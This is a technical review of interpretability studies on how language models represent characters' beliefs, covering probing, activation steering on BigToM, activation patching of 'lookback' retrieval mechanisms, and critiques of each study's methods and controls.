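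*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compares what a model says with what truth probes detect inside it. When prompted, Llama-3.3-70B fully adopted the identity of historical figures, but its representation of truth changed little. The character's views still had a slight effect. For all 15 personas, truth scores fell less for false statements the figure would have accepted, such as Darwin's belief in a luminiferous aether, than for false statements the figure would have rejected. The researchers caution that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text, rather than belief.

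The safest interpretation of the oracle label is truth in the story's world. To test whether it also reflects the model's own view, researchers could write stories that contradict well-known facts, such as one in which Paris is the capital of Italy, and label each statement as true or false in reality, in the story and according to the character.

### Better stories

Steele and colleagues designed their texts to block several shortcuts. In one type, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. The model has to complete a sentence about what color Carol thinks the cup is. Both colors appear in the text, so the model can't just copy the only color mentioned. The order of the painters varies independently of which one Carol sees, so always choosing the last color gives the right answer only half the time.

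They also report that Qwen2.5-3B scored 87% overall, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter Carol saw came first or last. The 7-billion-parameter models solved the task in either order.

The researchers then swapped which painter Carol saw without changing the painting events. If a model infers her belief from what she saw, its answer should switch to the other color, and Qwen2.5-7B's answer did so in 99% of cases. They also tested texts that state the belief outright, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue". Adding a clause about what Anna could see never changed the model's answer. These tests show that wording about what a character sees affects the answer when the model has to infer the belief, rather than whenever such wording appears.

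Another test made the two sources of belief conflict. When a character saw an object repainted in a color that contradicted her stated belief, GPT-4o-mini gave the new color in 91% of cases. When she didn't see the repainting, the model kept the stated color in 84% of cases, so it was not just repeating the last color in the text.

The texts in these designs are short and formulaic and cover only beliefs about visible properties, so the researchers call them controlled tests of a mechanism rather than broad benchmarks. The designs also can't show whether the mechanism is specific to minds. Testing that requires non-mental comparisons, such as the outdated photograph that Sahin and colleagues discuss.

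### Tracking events and inferring beliefs

A model may answer a question about a belief incorrectly because it misread an event or lost track of where an object ended up, rather than because it reasoned badly about the belief. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates these errors by using a conventional program for part of the task. A language model first translates the story into a list of formal actions, such as "open" or "move". The program applies fixed rules to check that each action is possible and to update the state of the world. The language model then answers the question using the resulting record.

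In the main experiment, the researchers compared GPT-4o's accuracy with and without the program's record of states. They took the human scores from earlier work.

| Benchmark | Translated events only | Events and checked states | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA (household actions) | 77.4% | 88.3% | 82.5% |
| MuMa-ToM (several people acting and talking) | 79.6% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| FanToM (conversations) | 74.7% | 80.0% | 87.5% |

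With ordinary step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o scored 61.4% on MMToM-QA and 41.8% on MuMa-ToM. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on these benchmarks mainly because they parse and track state unreliably. They inspected 40 of the remaining errors on the two benchmarks, and in 27 the model reasoned wrongly from a correct record. In one of these, Karen opens a microwave, sees chips and leaves them there, and the model infers that she was looking for chips.

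The conclusion is stronger for some questions than for others. On MMToM-QA, scores on goal questions rose from 43.5% to 85.7%, while scores on belief questions rose only from 85.3% to 91.0%. On MuMa-ToM, scores on belief questions rose more, from 57.8% to 88.7%. The program's record also lists what each character has seen and heard. Working that out is part of inferring a belief, so the experiment probably understates how much of the difficulty lies in inferring beliefs.

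Probing studies can make a similar separation. When a protagonist probe fails, researchers can check whether the model understood the story before concluding that it doesn't represent the protagonist's belief. They can ask it plain questions, such as what is in the pitcher now and whether Noor saw the swap. If the model gets those wrong, the problem started earlier, in tracking what happened or what Noor saw.

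### Checks for a probing study

- Are true-belief and false-belief stories equally common, and does the study report accuracy for all four combinations of labels?
- If what was seen and what is true determine the label, does a linear probe clearly beat 75% on stories that played no part in choosing the head or layer?
- How well can a simple classifier predict the label from the perceptual access cue or the statement alone?
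- Did the researchers shuffle labels among examples that share a suspected cue, as well as across the whole dataset?
- Do the stories name two competing values in random order?
- Does a probe trained on characters who see a change also work for characters who hear about it?
- Could the model answer plain questions about the events in the stories where the probe failed?
- Does changing the activations along the probe's direction change the model's answers?

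## Changing false-belief answers by steering activations

If a model uses a direction in its activations to answer questions about Noor's belief, pushing the activations along that direction should change its answers. Zhu and colleagues tried this on the two models they had probed, and Bortoletto and colleagues compared two steering methods on twelve others. Steering changed many answers in both studies. In some models, the answers came to depend more on what the character saw, but in others steering mostly replaced one answering tendency with another.

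### Two steering methods

Zhu and colleagues used inference-time intervention, a method that other researchers had developed to make models more truthful. The researcher ranks the attention heads by the accuracy of their probes on validation stories and keeps the best K. For Mistral-7B, K was 16 out of 1,024, the number that gave the steadiest results. While the model generates its answer, the researcher shifts the output z_h of each selected head:

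z_h → z_h + α·σ_h·θ_h

This is the general steering formula with a separate direction θ_h and standard deviation σ_h for each head. A matrix Q_h then converts the head's 128 numbers into a vector as long as the residual stream x, so the attention part of the layer computes

x_new = x + Σ_h Q_h (z_h + α·σ_h·θ_h)

with θ_h set to zero for the other heads. Multiplying out the bracket shows that the intervention adds Σ_h α·σ_h·Q_h θ_h to the residual stream. Nothing in that sum depends on the story, so the push is identical whether Noor saw the swap or missed it.

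In contrastive activation addition, the researcher takes N prompts, pairs each prompt p with a correct completion c⁺ and an incorrect one c⁻, and averages the differences in the residual stream at one layer:

v = (1/N) Σ [ a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻) ]

The researcher then adds α·v to the residual stream at that layer for every position after the prompt. When Noor misses the swap, c⁺ states that she believes the pitcher contains oat milk, and c⁻ states that she believes it contains almond milk.

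This average depends on the mix of false-belief and true-belief stories. Suppose each pair's difference is the sum of two parts, w and u. The first, w, is the difference between a statement Noor believes and one she does not. The second, u, is the difference between a statement that fits the start of the story and one that fits the end. In a false-belief story, the correct completion fits the start, so the pair contributes w + u. In a true-belief story, it fits the end, so the pair contributes w − u. With equal numbers of both, u cancels out. With only false-belief stories, u remains, and the vector also pushes the model towards completions that fit the start of the story.

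### Four directions in two models

Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B on 100 stories, each with a true-belief version, a false-belief version and two answer options. They compared steering along a random direction with steering along three probe directions. The protagonist direction raises the probe's estimate that the protagonist believes a statement. The reversed oracle direction lowers the estimate that the statement is true in the story. The joint direction comes from the four-way probe and points towards "true for the protagonist, false in the story".

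| Direction | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: both right | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| Protagonist | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| Reversed oracle | 84% | 49% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 44% |
| Joint | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

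Steering Mistral along the joint direction doubled its false-belief accuracy but lowered its true-belief accuracy by ten points. Steering along a random direction made almost no difference, so the effect depends on the direction chosen.

The protagonist direction did not help Mistral, although it is the one most closely tied to the character's belief. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger oracle signal may have overpowered it. Both directions that did help push away from what is true in the story. The reversed oracle direction was not designed to refer to Noor, yet it accounts for 16 of the 33 points that the joint direction gained. The joint direction itself may only combine "Noor missed the change" with "the statement is false".

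### Shifting a bias or improving tracking

DeepSeek's false-belief accuracy rose by 27 points, but the share of stories with both versions right rose by only one. Random noise did slightly better on that measure. The published accuracies are enough to work out how the 100 stories divide up:

| Result for the two versions of a story | Mistral, unsteered | Mistral, joint direction | DeepSeek, unsteered | DeepSeek, joint direction |
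|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 31 | 58 | 37 | 38 |
| Only true belief right | 64 | 27 | 36 | 25 |
| Only false belief right | 2 | 8 | 10 | 36 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 7 | 17 | 1 |

Unless an answer is invalid, a model that gets exactly one version right has given the same answer to both. It answers "almond milk" whether or not Noor saw the swap, or "oat milk" both times. Mistral did this in 66 stories without steering and 35 with it, so steering made its answers depend more on what the character saw. For DeepSeek, the number rose from 46 stories to 61 with steering. Its average accuracy over the two versions still rose from 60% to 68.5%, because it almost stopped getting both versions wrong. Steering DeepSeek would therefore look successful if only the average, or only false-belief accuracy, were reported.

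Even in Mistral, the push may not have improved the model's information about beliefs. Suppose the model computes a score that tends to be higher when the character missed the change, and gives the outdated answer when the score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is too high, the model will do well on true-belief stories and badly on false-belief ones. Lowering the threshold would correct many of the false-belief answers without making the score more informative.

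The size of this effect can be estimated roughly by assuming that the scores for true-belief and false-belief stories follow normal curves of equal width. Accuracies of 95% and 33% then place the curves 1.64 − 0.44 = 1.20 standard deviations apart. At that distance, lowering the threshold until true-belief accuracy is 85% would raise false-belief accuracy to about 57%. The measured figure was 66%, and with 100 stories the nine-point difference could be chance. Correcting a bias towards the facts would therefore account for most of Mistral's gain. The model already had the information about what the character saw, but that information had too little influence on the answer.

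### What the changed answers look like

Zhu and colleagues list every answer that steering changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. In DeepSeek, 56 of these 59 changes go from option b to option a. A preference for one letter cannot explain everything, because 48 of the 59 also move towards how things stood at the start of the story. Steering seems to have pushed the model both towards option a and towards the story's initial state.

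The letters also weaken the "both right" score. These lists include both versions of 16 stories, and for each story the correct option has the same letter in both versions. A model that always answered "a" would therefore get both versions right whenever "a" was correct.

Mistral's 33 corrected false-belief answers show no such preference, with 18 changing to "a" and 15 to "b". In 13 of them, however, the unsteered model had already described the right belief next to the wrong letter. In one story, Kofi does not notice an approaching storm. Without steering, Mistral chose the letter for the option about the storm, but wrote beside it that Kofi believes the weather is perfect for sailing "(but he is wrong)". Steering improved the answer by making the letter match the description, but Mistral had identified Kofi's belief without it.

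Some steered answers also add a remark about time. In one false-belief story, a teacher does not notice a power cut, and the steered model answers that he believes his projector is ready "(before the power outage)". In a true-belief story, Hiro watches the wind snap the branches off his bonsai, and the steered model answers that he believes it has overgrown branches "(initially)". Both remarks would make sense if steering made the model treat a question about the end of the story as one about the beginning. In false-belief stories the two questions have the same answer, so accuracy on those stories does not show which one the model answered.

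Strong steering can also disrupt the format of an answer. The grading scheme marks responses in an unrecognised format as invalid, and Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the fall in true-belief accuracy to such responses. Three of the ten true-belief answers that Mistral lost, including one about Noor, consist of the correct letter followed by irrelevant text. The ten-point drop therefore probably overstates the model's loss of understanding, but any setting that produces many unusable answers is probably also less useful.

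### Transfer to other questions

Zhu and colleagues applied the joint directions from the forward belief task to the other two BigToM tasks, in which the model has to predict an action or infer a belief from an action. If the directions represent belief, they should also help on these tasks.

| Model and task | True belief | False belief | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, forward action | 92% → 90% | 30% → 40% | 26% → 33% |
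| Mistral, backward belief | 91% → 73% | 22% → 38% | 16% → 22% |
| DeepSeek, forward action | 77% → 75% | 48% → 57% | 31% → 37% |
| DeepSeek, backward belief | 64% → 57% | 50% → 57% | 29% → 28% |

The results are more encouraging for forward action, where false-belief accuracy rose in both models with little loss of true-belief accuracy. On backward belief, Mistral lost more correct true-belief answers than it gained correct false-belief answers. DeepSeek lost as many as it gained, which is what would happen if steering simply favoured the original state of affairs.

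Steering along the same directions raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions in ToMi from 63.8% to 71.0%, although its accuracy over all ToMi questions rose only from 66.0% to 67.9%. Steering did not harm Mistral's general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 57.5% without steering and 57.7% with it, and its scores on three language tests barely changed. However, these tests would not reveal whether steering makes the model favor the start of a story.

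### Contrastive vectors in Llama-2 and Pythia

Bortoletto and colleagues computed contrastive vectors from the forward belief training stories used by Zhu's group and tested them on the same held-out stories. Steering with these vectors produced much larger gains than inference-time intervention. The last column below lists the layer used for each of the three steered scores, in order.

| Model | True belief | False belief | Both right | Layers |
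|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44% → 66% | 44% → 71% | 44% → 54% | 11, 31, 0 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 56% → 70% | 56% → 72% | 55% → 57% | 11, 10, 1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 52% → 85% | 44% → 88% | 35% → 66% | 12, 14, 12 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 84% → 97% | 56% → 94% | 47% → 91% | 12, 12, 12 |
| Llama-2-70B | 90% → 99% | 87% → 97% | 78% → 95% | 16, 19, 18 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 69% → 92% | 75% → 97% | 56% → 89% | 18, 25, 18 |

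In most rows, the three scores come from different interventions. For Llama-2-7B, the true-belief score comes from steering at layer 11 and the false-belief score from steering at layer 31 with half the strength, so no single steered model achieved both scores. One setting may bias the model towards the end of the story and the other towards the beginning.

Bortoletto and colleagues do not describe using a separate set of stories to choose the layer and strength. They seem to report the best setting for each column, because no score is below the unsteered one and the strength is zero where nothing helped. If they chose the settings on the test stories, the gains are too high, because luck could easily add a few points when there are dozens of layers and several strengths to choose from.

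The 44-point gain in Llama-2-13B-chat is the best evidence in either study that steering can make a model's answers follow the character's belief more closely. Luck is not a plausible explanation, since all three scores use the same layer and strength. A shift in answers towards the start of the story would not explain the gain either, because true-belief accuracy rose too. Always choosing the same letter would be right in only about half the stories. The added vector is the same for every story, so it cannot supply information about who saw what. The model must already have had that information, and the vector must have changed how later layers used it.

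Some of the smaller gains mean much less. Without steering, Llama-2-7B and three Pythia models scored exactly 44% in every column of all three tasks, most likely because they always chose the same letter. With inference-time intervention, two of these Pythia models scored 54% in every column, close to the 56% they would get by always choosing the other letter. Their ten-point gain may therefore reflect only a change of letter.

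The researchers also report a control in which the event in the story changes nothing, for example a musician starting to play while Noor works. For all twelve models, the control scores with and without steering are identical to the true-belief scores in the main results. The control table probably repeats those results by mistake, so the apparent improvement in accuracy from steering should not count as separate evidence.

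Bortoletto and colleagues reused the forward-belief vectors for the other two BigToM tasks, forward action and backward belief. In Llama-2-13B-chat, the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly rose from 38% to 54% on forward action and from 31% to 87% on backward belief. They again report different layers and steering strengths for different columns of results, so only the vectors transferred between tasks.

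The backward belief result is also suspiciously good. The steered model scored 97% on true-belief items and 94% on false-belief ones, well above the human scores of 82% and 72%. Steering could make a model choose the kind of answer labeled correct in BigToM, but it cannot supply the evidence that these ambiguous stories leave out.

This points to a wider problem with Bortoletto and colleagues' interpretation of the vectors as the direction for taking another agent's perspective. The correct completions differ from the incorrect ones both in matching the character's belief and in being right answers, so a vector for "the answer that fits this text" could produce much the same results.

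### Does steering work through emotion?

In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2026) studied what else changes inside a model when contrastive steering improves its answers. Steering Gemma-3-4B raised its accuracy on 1,000 BigToM false-belief items from 32.5% to 46.7%. They attribute the gain to emotional processing.

Each item has two options in random order, so guessing would score 50%. The steered model scored 32.5%, which indicates that it still preferred the wrong answer, here the true state of the world, although steering weakened that preference. Steering corrected 217 answers but made 75 correct ones wrong. The test has no true-belief stories, so it doesn't show whether steering made the model more sensitive to what characters saw.

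Chulo and Joshi report no comparison with a random vector. They trained their vectors on 752 examples from the same task and do not say whether they kept the test stories separate.

To measure emotional processing, the researchers had Gemma write 31,500 short first-person texts illustrating 45 "cognitive actions", such as perceiving an emotion or questioning an assumption. They trained a probe for each action and counted the layers between 10 and 20 in which it detected the action. Steering raised the count for emotion perception by 1.73 layers according to the results section and by 2.23 according to the abstract. It lowered the counts for questioning and for looking for a single best solution.

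These changes accompany the gain in accuracy, but they do not show that emotional processing caused it. To test that, the researchers would have to steer the model while holding the emotion-related activations at their unsteered values. If the gain then disappeared, that would support their explanation. They could also raise those activations without applying the belief vector and see whether accuracy improved.

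The probe results have a simpler explanation. If a probe has weights w, adding a steering vector v scaled by α to the activations changes the probe's weighted sum by α·(w·v), regardless of the text. If v happens to point partly in the same direction as the emotion probe's weights, steering will raise that probe's output even in a story with no emotional content. The probes were also trained on first-person anecdotes but applied to third-person stories about milk pitchers, which adds to the doubt about what they detect.

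### A stronger steering experiment

In a better experiment, researchers would choose one layer and one steering strength using a separate set of stories, then report every score for that setting. They would randomise the answer letters independently in the two versions, so that a model could not earn credit for both by always giving the same letter. They would also count invalid answers separately and check whether each letter agrees with the belief the model writes beside it.

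Random vectors alone are too weak a comparison. In inference-time intervention, the length of the added vector depends on σ as well as α, so two directions with the same α can produce added vectors of different lengths. The researchers should match the lengths and include vectors that represent rival explanations. One could come from statements about the start and end of stories in which nobody holds a false belief, and another from right and wrong answers to plain factual questions. If either worked as well as the belief vector, there would be no reason to call the effect a change in belief attribution.

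Asking the model more questions about the same story would also help. After steering, it should still answer that the pitcher now contains almond milk and that the coworker who made the swap knows this. If it answers "oat milk" to every question, steering has changed its account of events, or simply its preferred answer. A vector that changes only the answer about Noor would be much better evidence that steering affects how the model represents Noor's belief.

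To find out whether a model normally depends on a direction, and does not merely respond to a push along it, researchers can remove the direction from the activations of a model that already answers correctly. For a direction θ of length 1, they replace x with

x − (x·θ)·θ

which sets the component along θ to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If false-belief answers then fail while answers about the facts survive, the unsteered model was probably using information along that direction. If nothing changes, the model may keep the same information elsewhere, or it may never have used that direction at all.

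## Tracing how a model retrieves a character's belief

Steering can show that a model's answers depend on a direction in its activations, but not how the model works out a character's belief from the words of a story. To study this, researchers propose a step-by-step algorithm and use activation patching to test whether the model follows it. Prakash et al. did this mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, and traced the computation from the characters' names to the final answer.

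### Predicting the answer after a swap

Causal abstraction, the theory behind this method, treats an algorithm as a simplified description of a network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a way to avoid "just-so" stories, which are explanations unrelated to what happens inside the model.

To see how the test works, suppose a researcher proposes that a network adds three numbers by first computing the subtotal of the first two. For 1 + 2 + 3, the subtotal is 3 and the answer is 6. For 4 + 5 + 6, the subtotal is 9 and the answer is 15. If the researcher copies the activations that supposedly hold the subtotal from the second run into the first, the network should add 9 + 3 and answer 12. Neither sum equals 12, so the network couldn't have got that answer by copying a finished result.

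With stories, the researcher runs the proposed algorithm on an original story but gives one of its variables the value it has in another, counterfactual story. The output is the prediction. The researcher then patches the activations that supposedly hold that variable from the counterfactual run into the original one and compares the model's answer with the prediction:

interchange intervention accuracy = pairs of stories on which the two agree / pairs tested

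This accuracy measures how well the algorithm predicts the patched model. The predicted answer is often a wrong answer to the original question.

### The CausalToM stories

These tests need pairs of stories that differ in exactly one respect, and BigToM rarely allows that. Prakash et al. cite a story in which someone opens a gate and releases floodwater. If the gate stays closed, the rest of the story makes no sense. They therefore wrote a new dataset, CausalToM, with stories simple enough to change one word at a time.

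In one story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The researchers can replace any of the names, containers or drinks, using lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 contents. The basic version does not mention whether Bob and Carla see each other. Other versions add sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions."

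According to the instructions at the start of the prompt, characters form beliefs only from what they do or observe, and the model should answer "unknown" when a character has no belief about a container. In the basic version, Carla believes the cup contains coffee but has no belief about the bottle, so the model should answer "unknown" when asked what she believes the bottle contains.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95.7% of the basic questions correctly and 99% of those with visibility sentences. An appendix table, based on ten runs of 100 stories each, lists these figures as 95.2% and 92.3%. The researchers discarded the stories the model got wrong and tested each swap on 80 pairs. If a swap gives the predicted answer on all 80, its true success rate on stories of this kind is probably above 96%.

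### Ordering identifiers, pointers and addresses

In the proposed algorithm, the model marks each character, container and drink with its place in the order of mention. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object and beer the first drink, while Carla, the cup and coffee each come second. These marks, called ordering identifiers, don't depend on the particular word, so "first character" is the same mark whether the name is Bob or David. The idea comes from Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, who in 2024 located such marks in a small subspace of a model's activations. As Prakash et al. recount, editing the marks changed which contents a model linked to which box.

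The model uses the marks in a process that Prakash et al. call a lookback. It works like a cloakroom, where an attendant pins a number to a coat and gives the owner a ticket with the same number. The number on the coat is the *address*, the ticket is the *pointer*, and the coat is the *payload*. In the model, the address and the payload are in the residual stream at an earlier token, and the pointer is at a later one. An attention head at the later token finds the address that matches the pointer and copies the payload.

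Attention heads are well suited to this kind of matching. At the later token t, a head computes a query vector q from the residual stream, and at each earlier token s a key vector k_s. The weight it gives to token s is proportional to

exp(q·k_s / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. If the pointer shapes the query and the address shapes the key, a match gives a large product. Suppose the scaled product is 4 for the matching token and 0 for one other candidate. The weights are then about 0.98 and 0.02, so almost everything the head copies comes from the matching token.

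Prakash et al. suggest why training might produce such a system. The model processes the story before the question, so it has no information about which drink the question will concern. Storing an address beside each drink lets it retrieve whichever one the question requires.

### From the question to the answer

When the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the algorithm needs two lookbacks.

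| Lookback | Pointer at the final token | Where the address matches | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Second character, second object | At the word "coffee" | The mark "second drink" |
| Answer | Second drink | At the word "coffee" | The word "coffee" |

The binding lookback uses marks that the model stored while processing the story. The model placed the marks for Carla and the cup at "coffee", which binds the three together, and the marks for Bob and the bottle at "beer". The pointer comes from the question and passes through its tokens for Carla and the cup before reaching the final token. The payload is only a mark, which the answer lookback then uses as its pointer to retrieve the drink itself. For Carla and the bottle, the pointer would be "second character, first object", which matches neither address. The model should then answer "unknown", although the published pseudocode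 has no rule for that case.

To test whether the marks are stored with the drinks, the researchers reversed the order of the two sentences in the counterfactual story without changing their wording. They then replaced the activations at "beer" and "coffee" in the original story with those at the same words in the reversed story. The words stayed the same, but "beer" now had the marks of second place. A model that follows the algorithm should look up the drink marked as second and answer "beer", although Carla's cup contains coffee. The model's answers matched this prediction most often when the swap took place between layers 33 and 38 of its 80 layers.

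Another experiment swapped the marks at the characters and containers. If the pointer and address are copies of the same marks, the swap should change both, so they still match and the answer stays "coffee". If the researchers hold the activations at the drinks fixed, the swap should change only the pointer, and the answer should become "beer". Both predictions held, with the answer changing to "beer" when the swap took place between layers 20 and 34. These results are good evidence for the two copies, because if the swap had merely disrupted the model's processing, changing the addresses too would not be expected to restore the answer "coffee".

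### An answer that belongs to neither story

The most informative test examines the answer lookback. The answer to the original story above is "coffee". In the counterfactual, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with water, and the answer is "tea". The researchers copy the residual-stream vector at the final token from the counterfactual run into the original run, one layer at a time. The model's answer depends on what the vector contains at that layer.

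| Content of the copied vector | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| A pointer to the first drink | Beer |
| The retrieved drink | Tea |
| The names in the question, Carla and the cup | Coffee |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Coffee |

When the researchers swapped the vector between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer" in nearly every pair. When they swapped it after layer 56, it answered "tea". The "beer" answers are hard to explain unless the vector carried a pointer. The counterfactual story contains no beer, so the copied vector could not have carried the word, and the original run gave "coffee" without the swap. The vector seems to have carried something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. Between layers 52 and 56, the model replaces the pointer with the drink itself.

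This also bears on a debate about how models retrieve linked items. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes retrieval by position as the prevailing view and proposes two alternatives. In lexical retrieval, the model looks for the group that contains the name in the question, which here would give "coffee". In reflexive retrieval, the model uses a pointer to a specific word, and the lookup fails if that word is missing. It would fail here because "tea" is not in the original story. The answer "beer" therefore supports retrieval by position, at least in stories with two drinks.

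When a story has only two drinks, a swap might produce "beer" merely by suppressing "coffee". Stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks are a better test, because suppression alone would leave two candidate drinks. Prakash et al. tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on such stories and report the same binding and answer lookbacks.

The stories also do not separate all the marks in the algorithm. The first character always uses the first container and the first drink, so the pointer at the final token could mean "first drink", "first character and first object" or "first event", all of which lead to "beer". A story that began by listing the drinks in the opposite order ("There was coffee and beer") would help to tell them apart.

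### When one character can observe another

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, Bob should believe that the cup contains coffee. The two lookbacks described so far can't produce that answer, because Bob's marks are stored only with the beer. Prakash et al. propose a visibility lookback, in which the model creates another mark, called a visibility identifier, at the sentence about who can observe whom. One copy of this identifier stays at that sentence as the address, and another goes to the later tokens as the pointer. They think the payload is the mark for Carla, which the model could use to look up what Carla put in the cup and attribute the same belief to Bob.

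An early version of the paper by Prakash et al. includes the stories for this experiment. Carla, the observer, fills the cup with beer, Bob fills the bottle with coffee, and neither can observe the other. When asked what Carla believes the bottle contains, the model answers "unknown". In the counterfactual story, the drinks are tea and water, Carla can observe Bob, and the answer is "water". If the researchers transfer only the information that Carla can observe Bob, the model should answer "coffee", which again is not the answer to either story.

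| Activations replaced | Layers at which the answer became "coffee" |
|---|---|
| Visibility sentences only | 10 to 23 |
| Question and answer tokens only | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

The model clearly uses the visibility sentences. The researchers explain the gap between layers 23 and 31 by saying that replacing one set of activations changes either the address or the pointer, so the two no longer match. But the same gap would appear if the information moved to the question gradually. If half of it had moved by layer 27, replacing either set alone would transfer only half of it, and replacing both would transfer all of it. The evidence for a pointer and an address is therefore weaker here than in the answer lookback.

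The content of the payload is also uncertain. Prakash et al. blocked the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, then restored the connection one layer at a time. Blocking lowered the agreement, which stayed low even when they blocked only the layers after 15, by which point the characters' marks have formed. The sentence evidently needs information from earlier in the text. They speculate that this information leads to the observed character's mark.

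### Other models and the BigToM stories

Of the fifteen models the researchers tested, only Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored above 80% both with and without visibility sentences. The researchers repeated the swaps on the last two, again with 80 pairs each, and conclude that both use the same mechanism. Because they lacked the computing power to look for the smaller subspaces that might hold each mark, they swapped only whole vectors. With three characters, all three models could answer the basic questions, but none reliably handled the visibility sentences, so the three-character results do not cover the visibility lookback.

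Prakash et al. could run only some of the experiments on BigToM, and they call the results preliminary. One swap pairs a version of Noor's story with a story that has an unrelated plot. The right answer in Noor's story is "almond milk", the second of the two states it mentions, while the right answer in the other story is the first state. After the swap at the final token, the model should answer "oat milk", the first state in Noor's story, and it did so at nearly the same layers as in CausalToM.

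| Swap in Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Effective layers, CausalToM | Effective layers, BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer at the final token | 34 to 52 | 33 to 51 |
| Retrieved answer at the final token | After 56 | After 59 |
| Visibility sentence only | 10 to 23 | Up to 17 |
| Question only | After 31 | After 26 |

In both CausalToM and BigToM, the final token held a pointer to the right state, but the directions that encoded it differed considerably. The model may follow the same steps in both kinds of story but encode "first" and "second" differently. A monitoring tool built on the CausalToM directions would probably miss the pointer in BigToM.

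This suggests that steering could push answers towards the start of a story by adding a vector that favours the pointer to the first state, whatever Noor saw.

### What the stories leave untested

No character in CausalToM holds a false belief. Each container is filled only once, so Bob and Carla either know what it contains or have no belief about it. The model can answer the question about Carla's belief by looking up what she put in the cup. Prakash et al. note that earlier work had found something similar to the answer lookback in a task about the contents of boxes that involved no beliefs. BigToM includes false beliefs, but its visibility swap changes the wording, the belief and the correct answer together.

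The instructions also give the model the rule that connects observation to belief, which it would otherwise have to supply itself. The visibility sentences then state who can observe whom. In ordinary stories, a reader has to infer this from details such as a closed door or a turned back, and CausalToM cannot reveal errors in that inference. The experiments don't explain why models fail either, because they include only stories that the model answered correctly.

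The templates cover a small part of what people mean by tracking beliefs. They don't separate asserted from derived beliefs, as Steele and colleagues do, and they don't include second-order beliefs or a comparison with outdated photographs like the one Sahin and colleagues used to study divergence heads. Prakash et al. have traced only a way to retrieve the right item from a short text, given a character and an object.

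### Can a flexible mapping fit any algorithm?

A more general objection applies to causal abstraction itself. The variable a researcher is looking for may be spread over many activations, so the researcher often applies a mapping φ to them, swaps some of the resulting numbers, and then reverses the mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be arbitrarily complex, it can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumption is that each layer's activations still contain enough information to identify the input. A powerful mapping can then recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and produce activations that make the network output that answer. Because the mapping itself carries out the algorithm in that case, a perfect score is no evidence that the network does.

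Sutter and colleagues also show that such mappings can be learned in practice. They used sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". An eight-layer non-linear mapping achieved near-perfect interchange accuracy on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters at every stage of training, including the start, when the model's weights were random and it could not do the task.

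Prakash et al.'s experiments leave much less room for this. Most of them swap whole vectors, with no learned mapping at all. Where the researchers do look for a smaller subspace, they first compute up to 500 fixed directions from the model's activations. They then learn only which of them to keep, using 80 pairs of stories and another 80 for validation. If W projects a vector onto the chosen directions, the patched vector is

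h_new = W·h_counterfactual + (I − W)·h_original

This operation is linear, so it can't do the hidden computation that a deep mapping can. For the answer lookback, 20 of the vector's 8,192 dimensions were enough to swap the pointer, and 33 were enough to swap the retrieved drink. The early version of the paper gives 9 and 30, so the exact sizes depend on the fitting procedure. Swapping the whole vector produced the predicted "beer" without any fitting, which also makes that prediction a severe test.

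Linear mappings may also have learned part of the task themselves. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, their accuracy followed the Pythia model's own performance during training more closely than that of non-linear mappings, but it was sometimes higher than the model's. The researchers say they cannot formally justify preferring linear mappings, and they put more weight on whether a mapping generalises. A non-linear mapping trained on one set of names failed when they tested it on another.

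By that standard, the evidence for the lookbacks is mixed. The whole-vector swaps gave similar results in three models and partly similar results on a dataset that Prakash et al. did not write. The subspaces for the individual marks have less support, because the researchers looked for them in only one model and found different subspaces for different stories.

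## Testing whether the machinery is specific to belief

A lookback can retrieve what Carla put in the cup, but the same steps could retrieve facts unrelated to anyone's mind. To test whether a mechanism is specific to belief, researchers compare belief questions with closely matched questions about something non-mental. In 1990, Deborah Zaitchik devised a well-known comparison of this kind for preschool children, in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the photograph shows.

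Suppose a food truck is parked on Elm Avenue. Alice drives past it, and once she is out of sight its owner moves it to Juniper Lane. Alice will look for it on Elm Avenue, and a photograph taken before the move will also show it there. Asking where Alice will look and asking where the truck is in the photograph both call for the old location, but only the first question involves a mind. A component that matters equally for both questions is not specific to belief, but one that matters only for the question about Alice might be, as long as the wording doesn't explain the difference. In people, one brain region responds much more strongly to false beliefs than to false photographs.

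### An outdated photograph and a copied list

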